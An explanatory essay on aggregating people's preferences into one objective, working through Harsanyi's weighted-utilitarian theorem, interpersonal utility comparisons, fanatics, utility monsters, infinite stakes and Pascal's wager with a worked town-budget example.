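# Weighting people's goals in a single objective: the problem of extreme and unjustified preferences

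## Goal weights, utility scales and the weighted sum

Preference aggregation means combining what many people want into a single objective, such as a ranking of policies or a function to maximise. Governments, charities and committees do it, explicitly or not, whenever they act for a group whose members disagree. Economists study it in social choice theory and philosophers in ethics. The simplest method is to record how much each person cares about each goal as a number, add up the numbers, and pursue whatever has the highest total. The best-known defence of this method is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

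A weakness of the weighted sum is that someone with a large enough number on one goal can settle the result for everybody, wherever that number came from. It may come from a belief that few others hold and nobody could test, such as a belief about what happens to people after death. Writers since Harsanyi have started from the same sum and tried leaving some preferences out, correcting preferences for missing information, treating people's beliefs separately from their values, and rescaling or capping the numbers.

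### Adding up goal vectors

A goal vector lists one person's goals, each with a number for how much it matters to that person. Philosophers use similar lists for the value of things. In *12 Open Questions about Multidimensional Value*, Muñoz (2024) supposes that coffee is better in one way and tea in another, and models them as (10, 5) and (5, 10). One way Muñoz gives to compare them is to add the entries in each list.

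Write w_ik for the number that person i puts on goal k. A person weight, a_i, is a number that multiplies the whole of person i's goal vector before the addition. With n people, the aggregate weight on goal k is

W_k = a_1 × w_1k + a_2 × w_2k + … + a_n × w_nk

or, in words, the sum over all persons i of a_i times w_ik. The aggregate objective is the single ranking or function that results, here the ranking of goals by W_k. When every person weight is 1, the result is the raw sum, which takes everybody's numbers at face value.

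Suppose a town can afford only one of three options: a health programme, a cultural programme, or a rite that some people believe saves souls. Four residents have a say. On each resident's scale, zero means that the town funds none of the three.

| | Health | Culture | Rite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Cal | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Dee | 1 | 1 | 900 |
| Raw sum | 15 | 17 | 900 |

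The rite wins by 883 points, although three of the four residents put nothing on it at all.

The main reason to add people's scores instead of voting is that a sum counts how strong each preference is. Between health and culture, a vote would be tied, because Ann prefers health, Ben prefers culture, and Cal and Dee are indifferent. The sum favours culture, because Ben prefers it by four points and Ann prefers health by only two. But counting strength of preference also lets Dee determine the town's decision. If all her neighbours were like Ben, it would take 129 of them to outweigh her.

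### What the numbers stand for

To be useful, the entries must represent the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an example. A walker thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. She most prefers staying dry without an umbrella, then staying dry with one, then getting wet. If those outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the values are 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

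Economists and decision theorists use gambles to measure the gaps. Ann's 6 for health and 4 for culture mean that she would be equally content with a guaranteed cultural programme and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the health programme and a one-third chance of nothing. Dee's numbers mean that she would give up a guaranteed health programme for any chance of the rite better than 1 in 900. Numbers that represent a person's preferences in this way, including preferences between gambles, form a utility function.

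Harsanyi defended this way of measuring in a paper reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). His Mr X pays $5 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, yet Mr X buys the ticket, so winning must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing the $5. Perhaps he badly needs a car and the prize would cover the deposit. Harsanyi thought that such strong desires deserve higher social priority, and that people's willingness to take risks is good evidence of how strong their desires are. If a man risks his life to escape a government that bars him from university, others can be fairly sure that university matters to him a great deal.

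Everyone can agree on the odds of Mr X's lottery, but people may disagree about the odds that a rite saves souls. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and a stake is how much an outcome would matter to that person if it came about. The weight on an uncertain goal is credence times stake, as in the umbrella calculation. Dee has a credence of 0.9 that the rite works and a stake of 1,000 in its working, of which 100 concerns her own soul and 900 concerns other people's. The rite is worth nothing to her if it fails, so her weight is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. Ann, Ben and Cal give no credence to the rite and no value to its promised outcome, so persuading them that it works would not, by itself, change their weights from zero.

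The town can't tell from Dee's choices among the three programmes which credence and stake produced her 900. A credence of 0.09 multiplied by a stake of 10,000 would also give 900, and she would make all the same choices. If the claim were an ordinary one, the town could offer her bets on it for small sums of money and see what odds she accepts. But no bet on the fate of a soul could ever pay out, so the town has to take Dee's word for how her 900 breaks down.

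The utilities also cannot sensibly be added as they stand. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* explains that in the standard theory a person's credences are unique, but her utilities are unique only once someone has chosen a unit and a zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise use different units and zeros to describe the same temperatures. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, gives new figures that represent exactly the same preferences.

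Adding 50 to each of Dee's three entries raises all three totals by 50, so the choice of zero doesn't affect the town's ranking. The choice of unit can affect it, however. Dividing Dee's entries by 100, to get (0.01, 0.01, 9), changes the totals to 14.01 for health, 16.01 for culture and 9 for the rite. Culture now wins, even though Dee's preferences are the same and she would accept and refuse the same gambles as before.

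### Three possible faults in Dee's 900

Even if Dee is sincere and the town has understood her correctly, three separate things might be wrong with letting her 900 determine the outcome.

Dee's unit may not be comparable with anyone else's. Adding her numbers to Ann's involves an interpersonal comparison, a claim that one thing matters more to one person than another thing does to someone else. People make these comparisons constantly, as in Harsanyi's example of a family deciding who most needs the last nut at the end of a trip. The family can see who is hungry, but a utility function alone provides no such evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens equating Alice's 10 with Bob's 10 to equating an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving. This problem doesn't depend on religion. If Ben had written (3,000, 7,000, 0), which expresses the same preferences as (3,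 7, 0), culture would have beaten the rite by 7,010 to 900.

It may be impossible to say whether the problem lies in Dee's numbers or in her person weight. Muñoz points out that doubling the weight on a dimension of value and halving every score along it leaves every comparison unchanged, so there may be no fact about which model is correct. Likewise, a vector of (1, 1, 900) with a person weight of 1 contributes the same amount to the total as a vector of (0.01, 0.01, 9) with a person weight of 100.

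A different complaint is that Dee's belief may be unjustified. The rite's effect on souls is an unverifiable outcome, meaning that no available observation could confirm or refute that it occurred. Decision theorists often treat probability as a personal degree of belief, and on that reading 0.9 is just a fact about Dee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions other readings, including the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. If the town prefers that one, somebody has to say what the evidence warrants about souls, and defend Ann's credence of zero as well as Dee's 0.9. An unjustified belief can also be a problem when the units are fine and the goal is entirely private, as when a man wants the common budget to buy him a medicine that doesn't work.

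Dee's preference may also concern something that isn't hers to decide. Nine-tenths of her stake is about the souls of other people, quite possibly including three neighbours who want no part in the rite. That part is an external preference, meaning a preference about what other people have, do or become rather than about one's own life. Even if the whole town agreed that the rite worked and agreed on a common unit, Ann could reasonably hold that what happens to her soul is for her to decide.

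Expected utility theory treats preferences about other people like any others. A utility function can represent a preference for giving to charity over lavish dinners, or for dying over letting a child die. The forum post *combining individual preference utility functions* considers the method in the town example, or something close to it, in which each person's utilities are weighted by some measure of intensity and the sum is maximised. It raises the concern that many preferences are about the behaviour or experiences of other people. These include wanting to spread a religion, but also wanting others to have basic human rights. Of the three, this is therefore the hardest to call a fault with confidence. Dee's wish to save her neighbours has the same form as an abolitionist's wish to free slaves, which was also intense, concerned other people and rested on convictions that no instrument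 could check.

It matters which complaint someone has in mind, because resolving one does not resolve the others. Measuring Dee's and Ann's utilities in a common unit would not make Dee's belief any better founded. Even excellent evidence that the rite saves people would leave open whether Ann has to submit to it.

### Taking everyone as they are

The town clerk could avoid all this by crossing out the 900. There are good reasons to hesitate before doing so.

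One is respect for the person who wrote it. Harsanyi held a principle he called preference autonomy: in deciding what is good or bad for someone, the ultimate criterion can only be that person's own wants. He allowed corrections for ignorance and muddled thinking, but even then he took the standard only from the person's own preferences. Sen and Williams, who were critics of utilitarianism, traced its basic appeal to a similar idea, that it must be sensible to bring about what people want. Dee lives in the town, and its decision is supposed to serve her too.

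Another reason to leave the rite in is that a clerk who deletes it because she finds it absurd decides a religious question for the whole town, in a calculation where few people will notice. The next clerk may have different convictions and find Ben's 7 for culture frivolous. Adding the vectors unchanged keeps such opinions out, and residents can check the sum themselves.

These attractions are real, but the raw sum delivers less of them than it seems to, beginning with respect. Sen and Williams complained that once a utilitarian has noted people's utilities, individuals count for no more than individual petrol tanks do in an analysis of national petrol consumption. They also objected to what they called reduction, the practice of treating interests, ideals, aspirations and desires alike as preferences that differ only in strength. A sane person can criticise or give up some of her ordinary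 preferences. Criticising her own ideals raises much wider questions, since they are part of what she would criticise with. Dee would probably not recognise herself in the statement that she wants the rite 900 times as much as she wants the health programme. The raw sum already puts her faith on the same scale as a concert hall, before anyone makes any correction.

Neutrality is harder to defend, because a clerk who leaves every entry untouched has still given each resident a person weight of 1 and accepted whatever unit each of them wrote in. Recording Dee's preferences as (0.01, 0.01, 9) would have been just as accurate, and the money would then have gone to culture. The instruction to take everyone as they are does not determine which version the clerk should use.

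## Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open, from 1955

The town clerk needs to know whether Dee's 900 and Ben's 7 are in the same unit. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that economics, as a science, can't answer this kind of question. An economist can watch Dee turn down a health programme for a slim chance of the rite, and can watch Ben choose too, but each person's choices show only how that person ranks the options. Anyone who claims that Dee would gain more than Ben is making a value judgement.

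Robbins is often remembered for a stronger view. In the dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) names him as a very influential opponent of the idea that such comparisons can be meaningful. An article on Mises Wire disputes this, pointing out that Robbins didn't call them meaningless in his 1938 comment on the subject. That comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), was a friendly reply to his fellow economist Harrod, and Robbins wanted to show how little the two differed in practice. On this milder reading, the clerk may compare Dee with Ben but may not present the comparison as a measurement.

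Economists responded by trying to do without comparisons between people's utilities. Critics had discredited the old idea of social welfare as a sum of measurable satisfactions, and in 1938 Abram Bergson proposed that each person instead choose whatever formula for social welfare fitted their own ethical judgements. Economists generally agreed on only one restriction, that the formula should favour a change that somebody wants and nobody opposes. That left people free to add utilities, multiply them, or give extra weight to whoever had least. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) showed that if the formula also has to handle risk consistently, it must be a weighted sum of people's utilities.

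### The theorem

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use three assumptions:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies expected utility theory.
2. The aggregate objective's ranking of gambles satisfies it too.
3. The Pareto principle holds. If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, the aggregate objective must rank it at least as high, and if it is also better for someone, the aggregate objective must rank it higher.

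Expected utility theory requires that a person can rank any two gambles and that the rankings never form a circle. Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two gambles must not change which is better. However good or bad an outcome is, some change in the odds must be able to offset it. Dee meets this last condition, because she would keep the health programme if the chance of the rite were below 1 in 900. A neighbour who would give up the programme for any chance of salvation, however small, would violate it, and no ordinary number could represent how much she wanted the rite.

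From these assumptions it follows that there are positive person weights a_1 to a_n such that the aggregate objective ranks outcomes by

U = a_1 × u_1 + a_2 × u_2 + … + a_n × u_n

where u_i is person i's utility from the outcome. It ranks gambles by the expected value of U. This is the formula for adding goal vectors, applied to utility functions.

### Why the result is a sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the two-person case using an example about dividing fruit. The same steps work if the town is giving out vehicles, and Ann and Ben may each get a car, a bicycle or nothing. Each ranks a car first and nothing last, so each has a utility scale on which nothing is 0 and a car is 1. Ann would be equally content with a bicycle or a 60% chance of a car, so her utility for a bicycle is 0.6. Ben would swap a bicycle for any chance of a car above 20%, so his utility for a bicycle is 0.2.

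The aggregate objective has its own scale, which is 0 when neither Ann nor Ben gets anything and 1 when both get cars. Let w be its value when Ann gets a car and Ben gets nothing, and v its value when Ben gets a car and Ann gets nothing.

Suppose first that Ann gets a bicycle and Ben gets nothing. Ann finds this exactly as good as a 60% chance of a car, and Ben gets nothing either way. Both are indifferent, so by the Pareto principle the aggregate objective must rank the two options equally. The objective satisfies expected utility theory, so a 60% chance of something worth w is worth 0.6w, and so is Ann's bicycle. By the same argument, a bicycle for Ben alone is worth 0.2v.

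What remains is the value of giving bicycles to both, which can be called x. Compare two ways of using a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Both get bicycles | Neither gets anything |
| Second toss | Only Ann gets a bicycle | Only Ben gets a bicycle |

Ann has a one-half chance of a bicycle under either toss, and so does Ben. Both are indifferent, so the aggregate objective has to be indifferent as well. The first toss is worth half of x, and the second is worth half of 0.6w plus half of 0.2v. Therefore

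x = 0.6w + 0.2v

which is Ann's utility times w plus Ben's utility times v. The addition comes from averaging over the two sides of the coin, and the Pareto principle carries it over to the case where both people receive something at once.

The coin tosses also show how a critic could object. The first toss always leaves Ann and Ben alike, while the second always leaves one with a bicycle and the other with nothing. Somebody who cares about equality for its own sake may prefer the first, even though neither Ann nor Ben does. Greaves (2016), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that such a person has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for gambles. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond questioned the second assumption instead. If the town has only one car, tossing a coin for it may seem fairer than giving it to Ann, but under expected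 utility theory a toss between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either outcome.

Both objections are reasonable, and a reader who accepts either can reject the weighted sum. But they concern fairness between people, not extreme or unfounded preferences in particular. Like the weighted sum, an egalitarian formula requires a measure of how badly off Dee is without her rite.

The proof also assumes that the town can give Ann one thing and Ben another in any combination. Harsanyi's own proof used this assumption without stating it, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that he made it explicit only in 1992. The assumption can fail for a health programme or a public rite, which happens to everybody at once. The original version of the theorem can be proved without it, but then more than one set of weights may fit the same aggregate ranking. Everyone must also accept the coin's odds,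 and the theorem may not hold when people's beliefs differ, as they do about souls.

### The missing person weights

If both Ann and Ben get cars, the formula gives w + v, and that outcome has a value of 1 by definition, so the weights must add up to 1. The assumptions also require both weights to be positive, but they don't restrict them any further. With w = v = 0.5, a car for Ben alone (0.5) is better than a bicycle for Ann alone (0.3). With w = 0.9 and v = 0.1, the bicycle for Ann (0.54) is better than the car for Ben (0.1). Ann and Ben have the same preferences in both cases, but the outcome where Ann gets her favourite and Ben gets his least favourite is worth 0.5 from the town's point of view in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

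Putting Dee's preferences on the same kind of scale, with 0 for no programme and 1 for the rite, changes her vector from (1, 1, 900) to (1/900, 1/900, 1). If the other three vectors stay the same and every person weight is 1, the rite gets 1 point, health about 14 and culture about 16. By choosing Dee's scale, a clerk can make the rite win by 883 points or lose by 15 while still reporting her preferences accurately.

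Changing the units does not solve this problem. Because units are arbitrary, one can choose each person's unit so that it includes their weight, which makes U a plain unweighted sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also give the theorem in this form. But it guarantees only that some set of vectors exists for which the unweighted sum is correct. It gives no reason to think the residents submitted those vectors.

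In a note to the 1955 paper, Harsanyi conceded that his postulates allowed other considerations to affect the relative weights of different people. He thought further postulates could prevent this only to the extent that comparisons between people could have an objective basis. He also pointed out that ruling out negative weights would require another postulate, since the Pareto condition he used for the theorem covered only cases where everyone is indifferent. Under that condition alone, a clerk could treat Dee's preference for an option as a reason against it. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, therefore calls Harsanyi's results axiomatisations of "weighted utilitarian" rules. Utilitarianism itself counts everyone's welfare equally and holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare.

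### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had another argument, first published in 1953, that was meant to lead to equal weights. In it, an observer chooses between options for the town without knowing which resident he will be, with an equal chance of being each of them. If he satisfies expected utility theory, he will rank the options by his average utility across the four positions, which gives each resident a weight of one quarter.

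The economist William Vickrey had suggested something similar in 1945, with an observer who is uncertain only about his income and keeps his own tastes. In the 1955 paper, Harsanyi had the observer take on each person's attitudes and tastes as well as their circumstances. An observer who might turn out to be Dee therefore has to value the rite as she does, even if he values it little himself.

Respecting Dee's preferences in this way fixes the proportions within her vector, but the observer must still decide its scale relative to other people's. He has to compare how much better it is to be Dee with the rite than without it and, say, how much better it is to be Ben with the cultural programme than without it. Suppose he accepts the numbers in the table for Ann, Ben and Cal. If he thinks the rite matters as much to Dee as culture does to Ben, her vector becomes roughly (0.01, 0.01, 7) and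 culture wins by 16 to 7. If he thinks it matters ten times as much, her vector is roughly (0.08, 0.08, 70) and the rite wins by 70 to 16. He can reach either result while giving every resident an equal chance and accepting all of Dee's own choices.

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, showed that Harsanyi's argument needs all observers to make these comparisons in the same way, and he saw no reason to expect that they would. In his altered version of a fable by La Fontaine, a rich and worried banker would rather be a poor and lighthearted shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be the banker. Both fully understand what each life is like. He also cites Sen's example of a devout Muslim who eats pork and a devout Hindu who eats beef. The observer must judge whether it is worse to be the Muslim, with the Muslim's faith, or the Hindu, with the Hindu's. Without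 assuming that observers agree, Mongin could derive only the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem, in which each observer has his own average.

Harsanyi answered that observers disagree only because they know too little psychology. In his dictionary entry, he supposed that differences between people's utility functions are caused by factors such as genes, education and experience, and that psychological laws connect these causes to the satisfaction a person gets from any situation. The laws are the same whoever applies them, so observers who knew them would all arrive at the same figures. Actual observers have to estimate and will often be wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but their comparisons are meaningful even when mistaken.

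Mongin replied that this argument shows only that observers would agree about amounts of satisfaction, while the theorem requires them to share preferences between lives. Two observers might agree on exactly how satisfied the banker and the shoemaker are but disagree about which they would rather be, and better psychology seems unlikely to resolve that disagreement.

 

Harsanyi also described a case like Dee's, in which some people claim to get great enjoyment from a very esoteric kind of abstract art, and an outsider who has tried hard to appreciate it feels nothing. He admitted in the same entry that the outsider may have no way to tell whether these people really enjoy the art that much or are deceiving themselves. He took comfort in the thought that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases, but the town's decision does depend on one.

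The equal chances rest on the principle that someone who knows nothing about which possibility is true should treat all possibilities as equally likely. Many probability theorists reject this principle, so Mongin let each observer have his own probabilities of being each resident. Each observer's preferences then determine a unique set of weights, but the weights are usually unequal and differ between observers.

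A more direct way to get equal weights is to assume impartiality. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Everyone's utility must then be the same function of well-being, and the person weights are equal. The principle is hard to dispute, but the clerk can't apply it without knowing when Dee and Ben are equally well off, and Robbins had called that kind of comparison a value judgement.

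### Do the utilities measure welfare?

In the 1970s Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which Weymark later developed. The utilities in the theorem come from choices between gambles, and Harsanyi had given no reason to think they measure how well off people are. They rank outcomes correctly for each person, but the differences between them may not match the differences in how well off that person is.

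Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility function equal to the square root of well-being. Suppose one outcome gives two people 5 units of well-being each, and a second gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Total well-being is 10 in both. Total utility is about 4.5 in the first and 3.2 in the second, so the theorem's sum favours the equal outcome. Adding these utilities is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

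The distinction could change the town's choice. Suppose two believers would benefit equally from the rite, but one is bold and the other cautious. The bold believer would give up the health programme for a 1 in 900 chance of the rite, which gives Dee's vector of (1, 1, 900). The cautious believer would want at least a 1 in 10 chance, which gives (1, 1, 10). With the cautious believer in Dee's place, culture would win by 17 to 10. If Sen is right, the rite's enormous lead may partly reflect Dee's attitude to risk.

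In 1976, Sen made part of his case through an imaginary conversation. One speaker asks what welfare numbers could mean if they don't come from gambles. The other answers that they reflect his own views, reached by introspection, of people's welfare levels and the gaps between them. Harsanyi, who took the risks people accept as evidence of how strongly they want things, was not persuaded. In a 1977 rejoinder that Greaves quotes, he argued that if society ought to maximise a weighted sum of utilities measured this way, refusing to call them welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation".

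Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" had no settled meaning precise enough to say whether one gain was twice another. She concludes that Harsanyi was entitled to supply one, and that the dispute is largely about words. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this to calling one box twice the size of another, which could refer to its volume or to the length of its sides. But they grant Sen's logical point that if well-being has a measure of its own, utilitarianism needs an extra premise. The usual candidate is that a gamble is better for someone exactly when it offers more expected well-being. This isn't obvious, since it implies that a coin toss between doubling a person's well-being and losing all of it is exactly as good for her as keeping what she has.

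Sen's objection seems logically right, and Greaves's answer seems a reasonable way to choose a measure for one person's gains, but neither gives the town a common unit for comparing different people's gains. Greaves treats measurement and comparison as separate questions, and accepts that even if utility from gambles measures each person's well-being, Harsanyi proved only that overall good is a weighted sum. On any of these accounts, it would be odd to call most of Dee's 900 her welfare, because nine-tenths of it concerns other people's souls.

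### Using the theorem with goal vectors

If the town accepts the assumptions, the theorem gives it a good reason to add. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also describe another argument for adding, which Marcus Fleming published in 1952 and which doesn't involve gambles. It assumes that when a choice affects only two people, everyone else's situation makes no difference to which option is better. With at least three people and some technical conditions, this again leads to a sum. But the unit comes from judgements that a particular gain for Ann is exactly as good as a particular gain for Ben, so the argument relies on a comparison between people from the start.

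Harsanyi's theorem is about adding utilities across people. Adding up a single person's goals also requires assuming that each goal is worth the same to her whether or not she achieves the others. The issue doesn't arise in the town example because the town can afford only one programme. If it could afford two, Ben's utility for having both health and culture need not be 3 + 7, since he might have no time for concerts once he had joined the exercise classes.

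Harsanyi compared the person weights to probabilities. A rational person with too little evidence still has to act as if she gave each hypothesis some probability, and he thought someone making moral choices likewise has to act as if she compared people's utilities. The clerk's decision can be read this way. With Dee's vector at (1, 1, 900) and the other three person weights at 1, the rite beats culture only when Dee's weight is above about 1/56. A clerk who funds the rite is therefore acting as if Dee's weight were above that threshold, and one who funds the cultural programme as if it were below. Both can satisfy every assumption of the theorem.

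## People whose weights swamp everyone else's, from 1963

A small person weight can offset Dee's 900, but Harsanyi's formula doesn't limit how large such numbers can be. A resident who wanted the rite a hundred times as much as Dee does would win even at a weight of 1/100. Philosophers have invented several characters of this kind to test theories that add up preferences. Some want something terrible and others are in desperate need, so a rule for dealing with one may be wrong for another.

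### Hare's fanatic

*Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963), asks what a liberal could say to someone who tramples on other people's interests in pursuit of an ideal. Its main example is a fascist. The book argues that anyone who says "I ought to do this" must accept the same treatment for himself in the same position.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the book's simplest case. A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law lets creditors jail their debtors. B may well want to jail A. But if B says that he ought to, he accepts a principle under which C should jail him, and he is unlikely to want that. The argument still applies if B owes nothing, because he has to consider what he would want in A's situation.

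A fanatic can pass this test. If B believes that debtors deserve to suffer, and would sincerely go to prison himself for that ideal, the argument gives him no reason to let A off. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) describes a more extreme case, a Nazi so committed that he would prescribe his own extermination if he turned out to be a Jew. His view is monstrous, but he passes because he makes no exception for himself. Dee would also pass, since she would presumably want the town to save her soul even if she were an unbeliever.

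Hare later tightened the argument by treating an ideal as one more desire. In an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's collection, he said that someone making a moral decision has to set aside his own ideals, then count them only as the desires of one affected person among many. B's belief that debtors should suffer then counts only as much as B cares about it, and A's wish to stay out of prison counts against it.

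Under this approach, other people's preferences outweigh those of most fanatics. The exception is a fanatic whose ideal is so intense that it outweighs everything other people would have to give up for it. Hare accepted that, on his theory, a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to prevail if it were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering it would cause.

### Intensity or numbers

Hare thought nobody would ever meet such a person. He called it obvious that no actual Nazis had desires that intense. He also denied that people's horror at the imaginary case counts against his theory. People need moral principles simple enough to teach to children and to follow under stress, and they choose them to suit the situations they actually face. Their reactions to a fantastic case may therefore be unreliable. He said much the same about sadists. A victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys,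 the sadist may find a substitute or a cure, and indulging him would have enormous side effects.

Real fanatics' desires may be strong enough to outweigh those of their victims. Plenty of people have risked and lost their lives for terrible causes, which is good evidence of strong desire by Harsanyi's standard. Hare needed to compare the strength of a Nazi's desire with that of his victims' desires, but he offered no way to measure either.

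Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replied that a sum can favour persecution even when the desire for it is weak, if enough people share that desire. However little each Nazi gains and however much each Jew suffers, the total will favour persecution if the ratio of Nazis to Jews is large enough. Chang cites a 1988 essay in which Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, conceded this.

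Suppose that persecution takes 10,000 points from each victim and gives 0.01 points to each member of a hostile majority. Nobody in the majority is a fanatic in Hare's sense, because each gains only a millionth of what a victim loses. But the combined gains of just over a million of them outweigh one victim's loss. A majority of 80 million gains 800,000 points in total, so persecution raises the total whenever there are fewer than 80 victims. Counting the hostile desires at a tenth of their strength would only lower that number to 8. As Chang points out, if such desires are discounted by any fixed factor, they still outweigh the victims' losses when the majority is large enough relative to the number of victims.

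Chang also doubted that the problem is confined to fantastic cases. Xenophobia might tip a close decision about immigration or trade, and prejudice against gay people might tip one about a discriminatory law. Hare had given a reason why people's intuitions might be mistaken in strange cases, but he had not shown that they are mistaken in this one.

Chang's arithmetic is right, so limiting any one person's influence can't solve the whole problem. The rite could get 900 points from Dee alone or from 900 people who each want it by one point. The persecuting majority wins in the second way, though many people would be content to see the rite win like that and would consider it ordinary majority rule.

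### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. According to Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters*, Nozick's objection to utilitarianism is distinctive because one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's combined.

Suppose that an apple gives an ordinary person 1 unit of well-being and gives the monster 100, however many apples it has already eaten. Total well-being is highest when the monster gets every apple and everyone else goes hungry. This is true whether there are three other people or a billion, because each apple can go to only one eater, and the monster always gains more from it than anyone else would. When the town chooses one programme for everybody, however, opponents can add their weights together, so enough people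 like Ben could outweigh Dee.

The philosopher Derek Parfit replied in 1984 that nobody can really imagine this creature, because its life would have to be millions of times better than the best life anyone knows of for its pleasure to outweigh the misery of billions. But the monster doesn't have to be well off, because the sum depends on how much the next apple adds. A wretched creature could gain more from each apple than anyone else and still be worse off than all of them.

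Chappell's own monster is of this kind. It is very long-lived, nothing can kill it, and it suffers immensely at every moment. Resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of agony. If nobody owns the resources yet, Chappell finds it very plausible that the monster should get all of them. He is less sure about taking resources that people already have, especially if they would die without them, but he thinks the utilitarian answer, giving them to the monster, is defensible there too.

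He also discusses a smaller example in which the monster is at −220 and nine other people are at −200. There are ten units of a resource, and each can relieve the monster by 2 points or someone else by 1. Sharing the units equally leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199, a total gain of 11. Giving them all to the monster brings everyone to −200, a gain of 20. Some people prefer to share equally, but Chappell thinks it would be unfair to treat the monster's greater need as if it were the same as everyone else's.

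Chappell suggests that Nozick's version seems so much worse because people picture a creature whose happiness has a limit, and rightly judge that a little extra pleasure for it isn't worth everyone else's lives. Alternatively, they may believe that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off.

The suffering monster's weight is as extreme as Dee's but has none of its other possible faults, since it doesn't rest on a doubtful belief and concerns only the monster's own life. If the clerk automatically shrank every very large number, the monster would lose its relief for the same reason Dee lost her rite.

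### Infinite and absolute weights

Some people say that one thing matters more to them than any amount of anything else. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, considers someone who would not accept one second of torture even in return for eternal bliss. Taken literally, this preference means that torture is infinitely worse for this person than any happiness is good.

Suppose a new resident, Eve, would give up the health programme for any chance of the rite, however small. If the clerk writes her entry for the rite as infinity, the rite's total is infinite. Giving Eve a small person weight doesn't help, because a thousandth of infinity is still infinite. The other residents' finite entries make no difference, however many there are.

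Suppose Finn believes the rite damns everyone who lives nearby, and his entry is minus infinity. The total is then undefined rather than 0, as replacing the infinities with large numbers shows. If Eve's entry is N and Finn's is −N, the total is 0 however large N becomes. If Eve's is 2N and Finn's is −N, the total grows without limit. Eve's infinite entry could stand for either N or 2N, so the clerk can't tell from it which total is correct.

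The result is hardly better if Finn doesn't object to the rite but gives culture infinite weight. Both programmes then have infinite totals, so they tie, and they would still tie if a thousand more people sided with Eve.

The clerk could avoid this by comparing the infinite goals first, on a separate scale, and using everyone's ordinary goals only to break ties. A thousand people like Eve would then outweigh one Finn. But Ann, Ben and Cal would have no influence unless the infinite goals were exactly balanced. The method also gives up Harsanyi's assumption that a change in the odds can offset any outcome.

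Tomasik counts the refusal of torture as extremely strong but finite, so only vast amounts of pleasure could outweigh it. He thinks the person may be misinformed about the torture and may be giving too little weight to future pleasure. He doesn't think one person's infinite preference should dominate everyone else's finite ones. But he worries about overruling what people say they want, and would still take the preference seriously.

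Ordinary behaviour gives some support to this. Driving to a restaurant slightly raises the chance of a crash that causes more than a second of agony. Someone who thought a second of agony was infinitely bad would never go out for dinner if she could eat safely at home. If she accepts an extra one-in-a-million chance of the agony to have the dinner, her choice implies that the agony is at most a million times as bad as the dinner is good.

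That gives the clerk an upper limit, which "extremely strong" does not. The limit may still be far too high to protect the other residents, and some people really might stay at home.

### Pascal's wager

The best-known infinite stake is heaven. In the seventeenth century, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on God's existence even when the evidence doesn't settle the question. If God exists, the believer gains an infinite reward, and if not, she loses only finite worldly pleasures. If her credence that God exists is p, the expected value of believing is p times infinity, minus a finite loss. That is infinite whenever p is above zero, so a credence of one in a billion supports the bet just as strongly as one of nine in ten.

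This reasoning works well when nobody can verify the outcome. If someone sells the town a tonic, the clerk can see whether people recover, and repeated failures will make the seller's promises less credible. Nobody can check who has reached heaven, so a doubter may never find a reason to lower her credence to zero. Nobody can check the size of the stake either, so a preacher who can't interest the town in saving a thousand souls can claim that the rite saves a trillion.

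A common objection is that many gods are possible. If there is some chance that a jealous god damns everyone who performs the rite, performing it has both an infinite expected gain and an infinite expected loss, and the clerk again has to subtract infinity from infinity.

Another objection is that half-measures also have infinite expected value. Someone who tosses a coin and takes up religion only if it lands heads has half the chance of heaven, but half of an infinite expected value is still infinite. Going to a concert has infinite expected value too, if there is any chance that the music will lead the listener to God. In the town, Eve should be content with the health programme if it might keep alive somebody who will later pay for the rite. The wager then gives her no reason to choose one programme over another.

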